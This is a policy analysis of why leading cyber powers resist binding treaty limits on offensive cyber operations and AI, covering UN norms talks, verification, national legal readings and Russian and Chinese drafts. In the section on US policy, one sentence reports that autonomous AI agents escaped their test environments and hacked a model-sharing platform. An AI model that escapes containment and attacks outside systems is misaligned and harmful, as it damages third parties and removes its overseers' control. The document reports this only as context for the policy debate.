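# Why the leading cyber powers resist binding limits on offensive cyber and AI capability

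## What a binding limit would restrict, and which states matter

An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to disrupt, damage or manipulate another party's systems or data. The United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and Israel all run such operations. None has accepted a binding limit on its ability to do so, meaning a restriction that international law would oblige it to keep, normally under a treaty. Governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 1998 and have agreed on voluntary standards of behaviour. According to RUSI's *UN Norms*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations.

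AI is making offensive operations cheaper and speeding up both intrusion and defence, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (ICT is information and communications technology). A government considering a limit on cyber operations therefore also has to consider frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

### How an intrusion works

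Every intrusion needs a vulnerability, access to it and a payload. The US National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of a 2009 report on American policy, compares this to breaking into a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick, access is a way to reach the cabinet, and the payload is whatever the burglar does once the drawer is open.

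The work starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets an intruder in. Many publicly known flaws stay useful because owners take time to install the fix, sometimes sensibly, since a fix can break a program they depend on. A zero-day, a flaw the product's maker does not yet know about, is worth more because no fix exists. Large states have advantages over criminals in finding flaws. Some software firms let governments read their source code. An intelligence service can also buy or steal a copy of the target system and take it apart, or press a supplier to build in a back door.

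The next step is gaining access, which varies enormously in difficulty. Anyone can reach a public website, but the computers aboard a fighter aircraft have no internet connection, so an attacker would need an agent close to the machine or a tampered part in the supply chain. Once in, the intruder has to stay hidden, for minutes or years depending on the job. The payload matters only after that. It may copy files and send them to the attacker, delete or alter them, or shut down the machinery that the computer controls.

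Cyber espionage is secret entry into another party's systems to collect information without disrupting them. Herbert Lin, who directed policy studies at the National Academies' research council, adds that spies normally intervene as little as the task allows. According to the National Academies, espionage and sabotage differ technically only in the last step, the payload, though a saboteur's payload often doesn't have to run as quietly as a spy's.

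The overlap between spying and attack complicates any limit. A victim who finds an intruder may be unable to tell the two apart, and may respond to spying as if it were the start of an attack. Pre-positioning, which means gaining access to a system or planting malicious code in it during peacetime for possible disruption later, adds to the confusion. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, considers it evidently widespread in adversaries' power grids, transport controls and water systems.

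A ban on such intrusions would also ban espionage in the same networks. *Alternative Futures*, a later chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, treats that espionage as standard procedure for essentially all nations. Tikk's *Cyber arms control and resilience* cites research institutes that identified more than 250 state-sponsored operations between 2005 and 2018, and notes that the vast majority of known cases are espionage. A rule against entry would therefore mainly forbid something that governments consider normal and don't intend to give up. Drafters could instead forbid only the destructive payload, but then an intruder could sit inside a power company's network for years without breaking the rule until the day of the attack.

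### Use, targets and capability

A limit can restrict what a state may do, whom it may do it to, or what it may build and possess. The cyber examples below are adapted from *Alternative Futures*. The AI examples apply the same distinction to models that did not exist when the National Academies wrote it.

| What the limit restricts | Example for cyber tools | Example for AI models |
|---|---|---|
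| Use | No first use of a disruptive cyber operation | No disruptive operation by an AI agent without a human commander's order |
| Targets | No attacks on power grids or national financial systems | No use of AI models against nuclear command systems |
| Capability | No development or possession of disruptive code | No training of models above an agreed amount of computing power |

The rows differ most in how far anyone could check compliance. To verify that parties are keeping an agreement, arms treaties have usually relied on inspectors and on technical intelligence such as satellites. Neither would find much under a ban on cyber capability. The hardware is on sale in ordinary shops, anyone can copy the code and send it across the internet, and people who can defend a network already know much of how to break into one. An attack unit is also far smaller than a national defence effort,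 so a government could hide the unit inside that effort. The National Academies judged that such a ban would not be verifiable in any meaningful way. AI is partly different, because training a frontier model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which is harder to hide than a team of programmers. But the finished model is a file that can be copied like any other.

Limits on use and targets leave nothing to inspect in advance. States could promise to spare power grids and even mark them electronically as off limits, but an attacker could ignore the mark, just as one can ignore the red cross on an ambulance. The National Academies argue that the promise would still have some value because it discourages forces from training for such attacks and each side knows the other can reply in kind. If a state breaks the promise, though, the victim has to trace the attack to its origin, and the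 accused government can blame patriotic hackers who acted on their own.

Critics of weakly verified treaties warn of asymmetric compliance, in which one party keeps an agreement while another secretly breaks it or uses proxies to get around it. An outside inspectorate, like the one that monitors nuclear programmes, seems unlikely to solve this problem. RUSI calls the idea technically difficult and politically unacceptable. The political obstacle matters as much as the technical one, because the states that object to a treaty as unverifiable are often the same ones that would refuse inspectors.

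### What the United Nations has and has not agreed

A treaty binds the states that join it, while a norm, in UN usage, is an agreed but voluntary standard of state behaviour. A confidence-building measure reassures a rival or prevents a misunderstanding, usually without restricting what either side may own. The classic example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the two governments also agreed to give each other 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches. The nearest cyber equivalent of the hotline is a directory that has operated since May 2024 and lists diplomats and technical experts whom governments can contact about an incident. Advance notice has no obvious cyber equivalent, because cyber operations depend on secrecy and surprise.

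In 1998 Russia, wary of American information-warfare doctrine, proposed a binding treaty at the UN, but other states did not agree to one. The UN instead convened small groups of government experts, who met behind closed doors. The 2004–05 group ended without a report. RUSI attributes this to American opposition, while Tikk records that the members could not agree whether the technology threatened international peace. Cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, and on Georgia during its war with Russia in 2008, settled that question, and later groups issued reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015.

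The report of the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) offers eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms that are still central to the subject. All five of the states discussed here had experts in that group. Under the norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. Other norms concern human rights online and help with prosecutions. The infrastructure norm limits targets only loosely. Its full wording, in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report of the Group* (2021), covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state can argue that a given attack was lawful.

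Progress after 2015 was mostly institutional. The next expert group ended in 2017 after disagreeing over how international law applies. In 2018 the process split into a Russian-sponsored working group open to every UN member and an American-sponsored group of experts. Both reaffirmed the 2015 norms, as UNIDIR's *Rules, Norms and Principles* (2026) recounts. A second working group met from 2021 and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. It added no norms but created the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN forum on the security of information and communications technology.

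UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the Mechanism's organisational session for 30–31 March 2026, its first full session for 20–24 July and its first thematic meetings for 7–11 December. The forum decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The old disagreement over whether new binding rules are needed has carried over into it. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, report that one camp, including Israel, stressed during the working group's sessions that existing law is enough, while another, including Russia and China, asked for new binding rules.

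The experts agreed in 2013 that the UN Charter, which forbids the threat or use of force, applies to cyber operations. But most cyber operations between states fall below that threshold, and Tikk found Russia and the United States equally reluctant to offer guarantees about these operations.

The sequence also fits a pattern the National Academies noticed in the history of arms control. States at first know too little about a new weapon to decide what to prohibit, and by the time they know enough, they have too much at stake in it. The experts could not agree in 2004 that there was a threat, and by the time they could, a decade later, several of the participating governments had working arsenals.

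### Why these five states

RUSI estimates that perhaps fifty countries now have offensive cyber capabilities. Even if most of them signed a limit, it would achieve little unless the few with the most to give up also signed. The World Economic Forum's *Who are the cyberwar superpowers?* (2016) named the United States, China, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom as the states with the most developed capabilities, and the list is still fairly accurate.

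A more systematic attempt came from Harvard's Belfer Center. Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, ranked 30 states on eight objectives that a government might pursue by cyber means:

- watching domestic groups
- defending national systems
- controlling information
- collecting foreign intelligence
- building up commercial technology
- destroying an adversary's infrastructure
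- shaping international norms
- making money

They scored each state's intent on each objective from its strategies, its rhetoric and the operations others had attributed to it, and they scored capability with 29 indicators. The United States ranked first, followed by China, Russia and the United Kingdom.

Israel ranked 19th in the 2022 edition, behind New Zealand and Spain. It had ranked 11th in the 2020 edition, whose results Schneier (2020) reproduced in *Ranking National Cyber Power*. The drop is weak evidence that Israel became less capable, because Voo and colleagues used only public data and warned that secretive states would rank too low. They suspected several states of concealment, including Israel and China. The index also rewards breadth over skill. Vietnam rose from 20th to 8th because its score for intent increased, while its capability held steady. Voo and colleagues concede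 that public data cannot show how sophisticated an attack was.

The case for including Israel rests better on expert judgement. The International Institute for Strategic Studies' *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) sorted 15 states into three tiers. Its seven criteria included doctrine, intelligence, resilience, diplomatic leadership and offensive capability, according to Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* (2021). The study placed the United States alone in the top tier, and Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom in the second.

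Within that tier, the institute thought Israel and the United Kingdom would probably rank highest if security, intelligence, sophisticated attack tools and alliances mattered most, and China and Russia if money, manpower and boldness did, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *New Study Finds China Has Been Fooling the World*. It thought Russia and China were probably ahead of every country except the United States in offensive capability alone, according to C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower?* (2021).

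These rankings are judgements about secret programmes, and they go out of date. By 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* described China as a peer competitor of the United States in cyberspace. France is the hardest omission to defend. Still, the rankings consistently place the first three states among those with the largest arsenals, so a limit that left out any of them would leave one of those arsenals unrestricted.

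### Why motives have to be inferred

No ranking shows why a government refuses a limit. States keep their attack capabilities secret, and a reason they give in public can be true without being their motive. In the UN debate over the laws of war, for example, Russia and China opposed naming those laws among the norms, arguing that this would legitimise conflict in cyberspace. RUSI observes that some Western powers were not unhappy with the impasse, because it preserved their own freedom of action. RUSI also reads Russia's original treaty proposal as an effort to hold back the United States in a technology where Russia lagged. Both readings are plausible, but they are an analyst's inferences from what each state stood to gain.

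Several kinds of evidence can test inferences about why states refuse limits. Official statements show which reasons a government is ready to defend in public. Budgets, new military commands and exposed operations are harder to fake because they require resources, but the public record overrepresents operations that were discovered. Earlier promises, such as the 2015 US-China pledge against commercial cyber theft, show whether states kept their word when they could have gained by cheating, but seldom why. A formal model or wargame can show that a motive would be enough to produce a refusal, but not that it did. Interviews give more direct evidence of what officials think, if the officials are candid.

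Measurements of what AI models can do in cyber tasks also indicate how much a leading state would give up by accepting a limit. The United States and China, the two strongest of the five, held talks on AI in 2026, and the record of those talks shows what they were willing to discuss and what they excluded.

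## What the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel say against a treaty

The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel accept that international law applies to cyber operations, but they oppose a new treaty to restrict them. All three belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that obliges its members to make hacking a crime and to help one another investigate it. They object to treaties that would apply to intelligence agencies and armed forces.

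### The United States

American officials have made much the same argument under presidents of both parties. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, told a conference at US Cyber Command that established principles of international law apply in cyberspace. American diplomats conclude from this that states should work out how the existing rules apply before writing new ones. In written comments on a draft by the first UN working group, which met from 2019 to 2021, the United States called it premature to suggest that the law needed changing. It also objected to the word "upgrading" in a passage on the 2015 norms, in case the word meant making those norms binding. And it wanted any mention of the ban on the use of force to include the right of self-defence, which it regards as a deterrent.

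The most detailed public statement of the position dates from July 2025, when the second working group had a week to settle its final report. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) includes a transcript of the session on 8 July, in which the American delegate went through the draft almost paragraph by paragraph. The United States, she or he said, "cannot accept any language calling for the creation of new binding international legal obligations". The refusal explicitly covered the mandate of the forum that would come next, now the Global Mechanism. The delegate also asked the group to:

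- delete several paragraphs that looked ahead to further norms, including one that asked UN staff to compile a list of states' proposals
- promise instead to keep implementing the existing eleven norms
- remove references to a 2021 summary by the previous group's chair, which states had never agreed by consensus
- restore a sentence under which a cyber operation may count as a use of force if its effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber one that does
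- acknowledge a 2024 resolution of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement on the laws of war and digital technology
- leave out a proposed UN fund for training and technical help

Two of these requests would have strengthened what the report said about existing law. A government that wanted no legal restraint at all would be unlikely to ask for them. The request to delete the paragraphs on further norms is harder to explain, because voluntary norms are not binding and need no inspectors, and these paragraphs only listed proposals. The delegate argued that states had not agreed that any gap existed, and that they still had plenty of work to do on existing norms.

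That last reason is somewhat persuasive for governments with small cyber staffs, though Singapore, speaking next, thought states could implement old norms and discuss new ones at the same time. The reason is much less persuasive for the United States, given its own capacity.

The United States got much of what it wanted. An earlier draft had given the new UN cybersecurity forum a separate group on international law. According to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), the United States and some European governments worried that states would use the group to propose a treaty. African states replied that creating a place for discussion did not predetermine the outcome. The next draft did not include the group.

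An analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes a trade in which the final text lost both the Red Cross resolution and earlier language reaffirming existing law, to balance requests to remove references to a proposed treaty. RUSI reads the report more favorably, as reinforcing the law. If the Stimson Center is right, governments that call existing law sufficient accepted a report that said less about it, and kept the treaty out. This suggests that keeping the treaty out mattered more to them than reaffirming existing law. That inference is tentative, because the same governments also wanted a consensus report so that the new forum could exist, and Global Partners Digital noticed considerable fatigue at the talks.

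The American refusal thus came before the Global Mechanism's first full session in July 2026, and the consensus rule lets Washington maintain it there for as long as it likes. The transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) shows that members opened the session by adopting an agenda they had failed to agree on in March. United Nations transcripts also show that, at the next meeting, China objected to letting the chair choose discussion topics by how much support they had, which it compared to voting.

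The Pacific state of Kiribati made an argument similar to the one the United States had made a year earlier. Its delegate said members already had eleven norms and should consolidate them before adding more. Kiribati has no notable offensive cyber force, so the argument for implementing existing norms first is more than an excuse invented by large powers.

American officials are blunter about AI and give different reasons. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, speaks on it most often. At the UN Security Council in 2025 he called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warned against subjecting the technology to bureaucracies and centralised control, according to New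 India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*.

President Trump also rejected international regulation of AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" and said he was unwilling to stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported his announcement that the US government would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

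The Security Council met on the subject the next day, at France's initiative. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Cyber operations were part of the reason for the meeting. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks available to more people, which makes it a matter of international security. Two months earlier, autonomous agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

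Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could*, 2026). He wanted each country to write its own rules and build its own capacity to understand and use the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, 2026).

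The reported reasons are growth and national control. They do not include verification, which comes up often in the cyber debate. Kratsios did not say exactly what counts as global governance, which could cover anything from a treaty on military AI to a shared method for testing chatbots.

The United States does accept some cooperation short of a treaty. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that the administration opposed frameworks set by international bodies but was discussing with allies how to respond together to certain security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). In September, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

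American policy on AI depends much more on who is president than American policy on cyber treaties does. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights, as did the United Kingdom and Israel. The convention leaves out national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect national security. All three governments have been willing to sign a binding text on AI as long as it did not cover their armed forces or intelligence services.

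### The United Kingdom

Britain's lawyers have explained its position more fully than its diplomats have. In a 2018 speech at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, the attorney general Jeremy Wright said that international law applies to cyber operations, but that it currently contains no specific rule that entering another state's networks without permission violates that state's sovereignty. Some governments hold that such an intrusion does violate sovereignty, even if it does no harm.

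Wright treated the ban on intervention as the main limit on cyber operations that fall short of force. The ban forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Hacking a voting system to alter an election result would violate it. Suella Braverman, a later attorney general, added examples in 2022, including operations that disrupt energy supplies, medical care or the financial system. Wright also argued that a state responding to a covert intrusion need not always warn the intruder first.

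On this reading, an agency that copies files from a foreign ministry, or keeps hidden access to a foreign power company's network, breaks no rule specific to cyberspace unless it goes on to coerce someone. Most espionage and much pre-positioning therefore break no such rule. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, expressed a similar view in 2020, saying that state practice did not support a general prohibition on entering foreign networks without consent.

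A government can oppose a treaty without reading existing law so permissively. France also thinks existing law is enough, and in July 2025 it asked the UN working group to delete two of the paragraphs on new norms that the United States also wanted removed. Yet the French armed forces ministry declared in 2019 that a cyberattack on French systems can in itself violate French sovereignty. Britain shares France's view that no new law is needed but disagrees with it about how much existing law forbids.

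The United Kingdom's main diplomatic initiative is the Pall Mall Process, which it launched with France in February 2024. It covers spyware and other hacking tools that companies sell to governments and private clients. The United States joined the opening declaration, but Israel, home of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus phone spyware, did not. In April 2025, more than twenty states backed the process's code of practice on how governments should regulate this market and act as customers in it. The code is voluntary and allows for states to use such tools for legitimate purposes.

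A government with its own skilled developers gives up little by supporting the Pall Mall Process code, while states that must buy their hacking tools lose the most. The process is therefore poor evidence of how Britain would respond to a limit on operations by its own agencies. The initiative can still be sincere, since spyware has harmed journalists and dissidents and could be used against British officials.

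Britain's position on AI appears to have shifted. In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Its stated complaint was that the text was too weak, which is nearly the opposite of the American complaint. Many commentators suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the British government denied.

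British ministers' later statements fit the stated reason fairly well. In September 2025 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that superintelligence was on the horizon, in a speech published as *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*. In July 2026 the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, called for global rules and thought Britain should expect less from Washington, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*.

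By September the prime minister was offering to lead the effort, according to the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (2026). Ed Miliband, who had followed Cooper as foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development, Borenstein and Peltz reported.

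Standards for building frontier models would mainly restrain foreign companies, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to pursue the plan but says that Britain needs the United States and China on board. According to Stan, Washington had already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Miliband's reported remarks were about developing AI safely, and they leave open whether Britain's cyber forces should accept limits on how they use it.

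### Israel

Israel has said little publicly on the subject. Its main statement is a speech that Roy Schöndorf, then deputy attorney general for international law, gave to a US Naval War College conference in December 2020. Schöndorf accepted that international law applies to cyber operations, but he warned against assuming that a rule made for land or sea carries over unchanged. He wanted governments to check each rule before extending it, because cyberspace is largely in private hands, changes quickly and has little to do with borders, and because states keep most of what they do there secret.

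This caution mattered most in how Schöndorf read the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilian objects. He said that only tangible things count as objects, so deleting a civilian database would not break that particular rule unless the deletion could be expected to cause physical damage. He also thought that an operation that stops a system from working without physically damaging anything is not legally an "attack". Many other lawyers disagree, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has argued that disabling a system can be an attack.

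Schöndorf was also cautious about the law that applies in peacetime. He saw too little state practice to call the 2015 norm on the misuse of a state's territory a legal obligation, though some governments believe it already reflects binding law. He also thought that a government does not have to publish its evidence when it accuses another of an attack. He was less definite than Wright about whether intrusion alone violates sovereignty, and mostly described the difficulties.

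Gronke and Steinbrecher found that Israel has sided at the UN with the states that see no need for new rules. Digital Watch also lists it among the delegations that echoed the American concern about new norms in July 2025. Neither position is a developed case against a treaty. Israeli officials have published far less on the subject than their American and British counterparts, and much of what is known about their view comes from one speech by a lawyer who has since left the post.

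There is even less on record about Israel's position on military AI. In February 2023 Israel took part in a conference in The Hague on the responsible military use of AI, but did not sign the non-binding call to action at its close, which more than fifty governments supported, including the United States and China. In the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, Israel has opposed a new treaty and argued that such weapons might in some circumstances reduce harm to civilians. Apart from the Council of Europe convention, it has shown little public interest in international rules for AI.

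Israel's refusals are limited evidence of its views on cyber operations, because it has avoided other arms treaties too and would probably avoid a cyber treaty whatever those views were. It has stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but never ratified it.

### How well the shared arguments hold up

The claim that existing law is enough depends heavily on how a government reads that law. On the French reading, it already restrains much of what intelligence agencies and armed forces do in foreign networks. On the British and Israeli readings, many operations below the level of force, and some in wartime, break no specific rule. According to Global Partners Digital, Russia and Iran argued in March 2023 that states can be held to account for peacetime attacks only under a binding agreement. Both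 had their own reasons for wanting one, and the UN Charter still applies in peacetime. But the permissive readings help their case, and Britain and Israel could more convincingly call existing law sufficient if they thought it forbade more.

Critics of a treaty also say that nobody can define what it would ban, since the program a consultant uses to test a bank's defences can also be used to break into the bank. This is a serious problem for a limit on capability but a much smaller one for a limit on use or targets, which can be written in terms of effects. In July 2025 the United States itself asked for a test based on effects.

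James A. Lewis, the American expert who wrote RUSI's analysis, suggests a rule against placing malware in other countries' infrastructure in peacetime for later disruption. He admits that lawyers would argue about "peacetime", but the rest of the rule is clear enough. He thinks states won't define the use of force because the major ones regard it as a political decision that they want to make themselves. If he is right, definitions are hard to agree on partly because some governments prefer not to have them.

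A better objection is that a treaty would be hard to verify. Christopher Ford made this objection in 2010 in *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control*, an essay for the American journal *The New Atlantis*. He later held a senior State Department post dealing with arms control and non-proliferation. In 2009, the National Academies had reached much the same judgement about a ban on cyber capability.

Still, the United States and Britain have accepted unverified commitments before. Both helped to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union then broke it on an enormous scale, which gives officials a good reason not to accept another unverified treaty. RUSI cites the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding agreement to restrict missile exports, as a more successful example. Its members use shared intelligence to check on one another, and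 they have seldom broken its rules. But they agree about the danger, while Washington and Moscow have no common view of cyber operations.

A government could reasonably refuse a binding cyber treaty because it can't be verified. That objection doesn't apply to further voluntary norms, which the United States also opposed in July 2025.

On AI, cheating does not appear to be the US administration's main worry. At the Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked governments to work out how to verify what models are able to do, Borenstein and Peltz reported. Kratsios reportedly answered that the world should not have new governing structures at all. An administration worried mainly about cheating might have taken up Amodei's request, or at least explained why it wouldn't work.

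Western governments also fear that a security treaty would be used to justify censorship, because Russia and China prefer the term "information security", which can cover political content as well as attacks on computers. Ford made this a central part of his case, and RUSI also thinks Russia wants to use an agreement to constrain speech. The argument would suit officials who want to keep their freedom to hack, but Global Partners Digital, a human rights group with no cyber operations to protect, shares the fear. It points to the UN's recent convention on cybercrime, which rights groups widely regard as a danger to the people it might be used against.

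The three governments could propose a narrow treaty limited to hospitals and power grids, with no controls on content, but none of them has done so. They might answer that they could not keep it narrow, because once the UN opens negotiations, every member can add clauses, and many states persistently seek controls on content. That is a fair reason to avoid UN negotiations, but a small group of states could still agree on a text among themselves and invite others to join, as the founders of several arms agreements did.

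Lewis adds that Washington and its allies distrust a binding accord partly because Russia proposed it. The AI debate offers a rough test of how much this matters, because the proposals there have come from friendly governments and American companies. In September 2026, a coalition of twenty nations, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for a global oversight body (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). France brought the matter to the Security Council, Britain wanted global standards, and the heads of two leading American AI companies asked for safeguards, but Washington still refused the proposals.

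The test is imperfect because American officials may distrust any global body that includes China, whoever proposed it. The administration's AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a policy action, according to CSIS. But dislike of the proposer cannot be the main reason for refusing proposals from Germany and Canada.

### Reading motives from official statements

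Lewis's remark that some Western powers were content with deadlock deserves attention because he was rapporteur for several of the UN expert groups. He helped draft their reports and saw what delegations fought over and what they let go. While the deadlock over the laws of war lasted, Western governments could also leave Russia and China to take the blame.

UN negotiations routinely leave out espionage, and the expert groups discussed offensive operations only in general terms. RUSI attributes this to the major cyber powers, which wanted to limit discussion of both subjects. On this account, the three governments had already helped keep a treaty's most important subjects out of the UN talks when they argued publicly against one.

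Lewis doesn't name the governments that are content with the deadlock, though, and being content with it is different from causing it. He also offers another explanation, which doesn't assume that governments want to attack anyone. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into decades of arms control, and no cyberattack has caused as much fear. A government that simply saw no urgent need for a treaty would make the same speeches as one determined to protect its arsenal.

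A government may also have more than one motive, since several departments clear the statement its delegate reads out in New York. The lawyers may worry about free speech, the diplomats about Russia, and the military about losing access to foreign networks, and all of them can support the same wording. Only internal records would show whose objection was decisive, and governments rarely publish those during the dispute.

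A state's legal positions reveal more than its speeches against a treaty, because other states can cite those positions against it. When Wright denied that intrusion alone violates sovereignty, Britain gave up a legal complaint it could have made against Russian and Chinese intruders in its own networks. Israel similarly gave up a legal protection for its own data. If deleting a civilian database is not an attack on a civilian object, the rule against such attacks does not stop an enemy from deleting Israeli databases. Both governments may simply have thought they were reading the law correctly. But both are frequent targets, and they chose readings that left their own operators freer over more protective ones that were available.

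## What Russia and China propose, and what their proposals leave out

Russia and China want new binding rules for cyberspace, but they resist limits on capability. Most of the rules they propose would govern how states use cyber tools and what information crosses borders. Under the main provisions of Russia's latest draft, a state could sign and keep all its cyber weapons.

### The drafts of 1998 to 2015

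Russia's first proposal was a draft resolution for the UN General Assembly in 1998. According to *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, a chapter from the Moscow research institute PIR Center, the original draft called for developing "international legal regimes" to secure global information systems and fight information terrorism and crime. The United States and other mainly Western governments objected. Russia settled for "international principles", and the resolution passed by consensus that December. It prohibited nothing, so there was nothing to verify, and it did not cover espionage or proxies.

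Two years later Russia sent the UN draft principles that went much further. Under them, states would have refrained from developing, creating or using means of damaging another state's information systems. This limit on capability is probably the clearest Russia has proposed.

Two texts followed in September 2011. One was Russia's first concept for a binding convention. Its parties would have refrained from using force against one another's "information space" and acted to limit the proliferation of "information weapons". The concept defined information war to include mass psychological campaigns meant to destabilise a society, so a hostile broadcaster might have counted as a weapon.

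The other text was a code of conduct that Russia and China sent to the UN with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. States that joined would have pledged not to use networks for hostile acts or aggression, and not to proliferate information weapons. They would also have helped curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". The code was voluntary, so China's best-known joint proposal with Russia was no more binding than the norms the UN experts later agreed on.

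The pledge on proliferation was also weaker than it looked, because a state that promises not to spread a weapon can still keep its own, as the five recognised nuclear powers do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 2015 six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia, submitted a revised code, which was also voluntary. It replaced the clause on information weapons with a pledge not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability. It kept the passage on extremist and separatist content and the one against states that exploit a dominant position in technology.

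Neither code banned espionage, explicitly addressed proxies or provided for inspection. The sponsors may have dropped the reference to information weapons because nobody could define them, or because by 2015 they had more such weapons of their own to lose, and the timing fits both explanations.

### The 2023 convention concept

Russia presented its current proposal, a concept for a UN Convention on Ensuring International Information Security, to the UN working group in March 2023. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria co-sponsored it, but China did not. An updated version followed in December 2024, according to *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026). Painter was formerly the top American cyber diplomat.

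PIR Center singles out these provisions as critical for Russia:

- States would refrain from the threat or use of force against one another's networks.
- They would not use the technology to undermine another state's sovereignty or territorial integrity, or to interfere in its internal affairs.
- They would not make baseless accusations of cyberattacks, especially to justify sanctions.
- They would settle disputes peacefully, including through consultations between the agencies that handle cyber incidents.
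- Each state would have a sovereign right to secure its national information space, and to manage its "information and cultural space" under its own laws.

None of these provisions restricts what a state may develop or possess. The closest is a separate list of threats, which includes hidden functions in products and manufacturers who conceal vulnerabilities. These threats fit technology companies better than they fit intelligence services that stockpile zero-days.

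The list of threats is less clear about espionage. It includes using information resources under another state's jurisdiction without that state's consent, which, read literally, would cover almost any intrusion to collect information. But a government could equally argue that quiet collection doesn't undermine anyone's sovereignty, as Britain's reading of existing law more or less allows. The drafters would have named espionage if they had wanted to ban it.

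Proxies don't appear among the main provisions either, which leaves plenty of room for asymmetric compliance.

By contrast, the concept is detailed about content. It treats the spread of information that harms a state's political, social, spiritual, moral or cultural foundations as a threat. It also calls for mechanisms to remove online anonymity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention*. Those clauses would restrain journalists and dissidents far more than they would restrain a military hacking unit.

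The concept provides for verification and regular review conferences. But verification eventually requires someone to name a violator, and the clause on baseless accusations would make naming one riskier. Asking for evidence is reasonable, since a skilled intruder can plant false clues, but the best evidence often comes from intelligence sources that a government won't reveal. Pavlova and colleagues expect the clause to set a standard of proof so high that state-backed attackers could use it to avoid blame.

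### Russia's renewed call in July 2026

On 22 July 2026, at the Global Mechanism's first full session, Russia's delegate called the voluntary norms clearly insufficient and asked states to make them legally binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate argued that only binding status can guarantee compliance and remove differences of interpretation. The delegate presented a treaty on conflict between states as the next logical step after the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia had initiated and 78 countries had signed by then.

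A binding treaty would not achieve either aim by itself. States bound by the UN Charter disagree about what it means, and Russia invaded Ukraine while bound by it, as France pointed out at the same meeting. The cybercrime convention is also a weak precedent, because it obliges governments to prosecute hackers and fraudsters but puts no comparable restraint on the governments' own operations.

In the same speech, the delegate rejected any duty to report on compliance with the voluntary norms. Several delegations want states to fill in a checklist of the steps they have taken. Russia was willing to discuss a voluntary checklist but objected to any arrangement in which some states would report to others. A state could consistently refuse to report on voluntary promises but agree to report under a treaty. Still, a government that wanted proof of compliance could have used the checklist as practice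 for treaty reporting.

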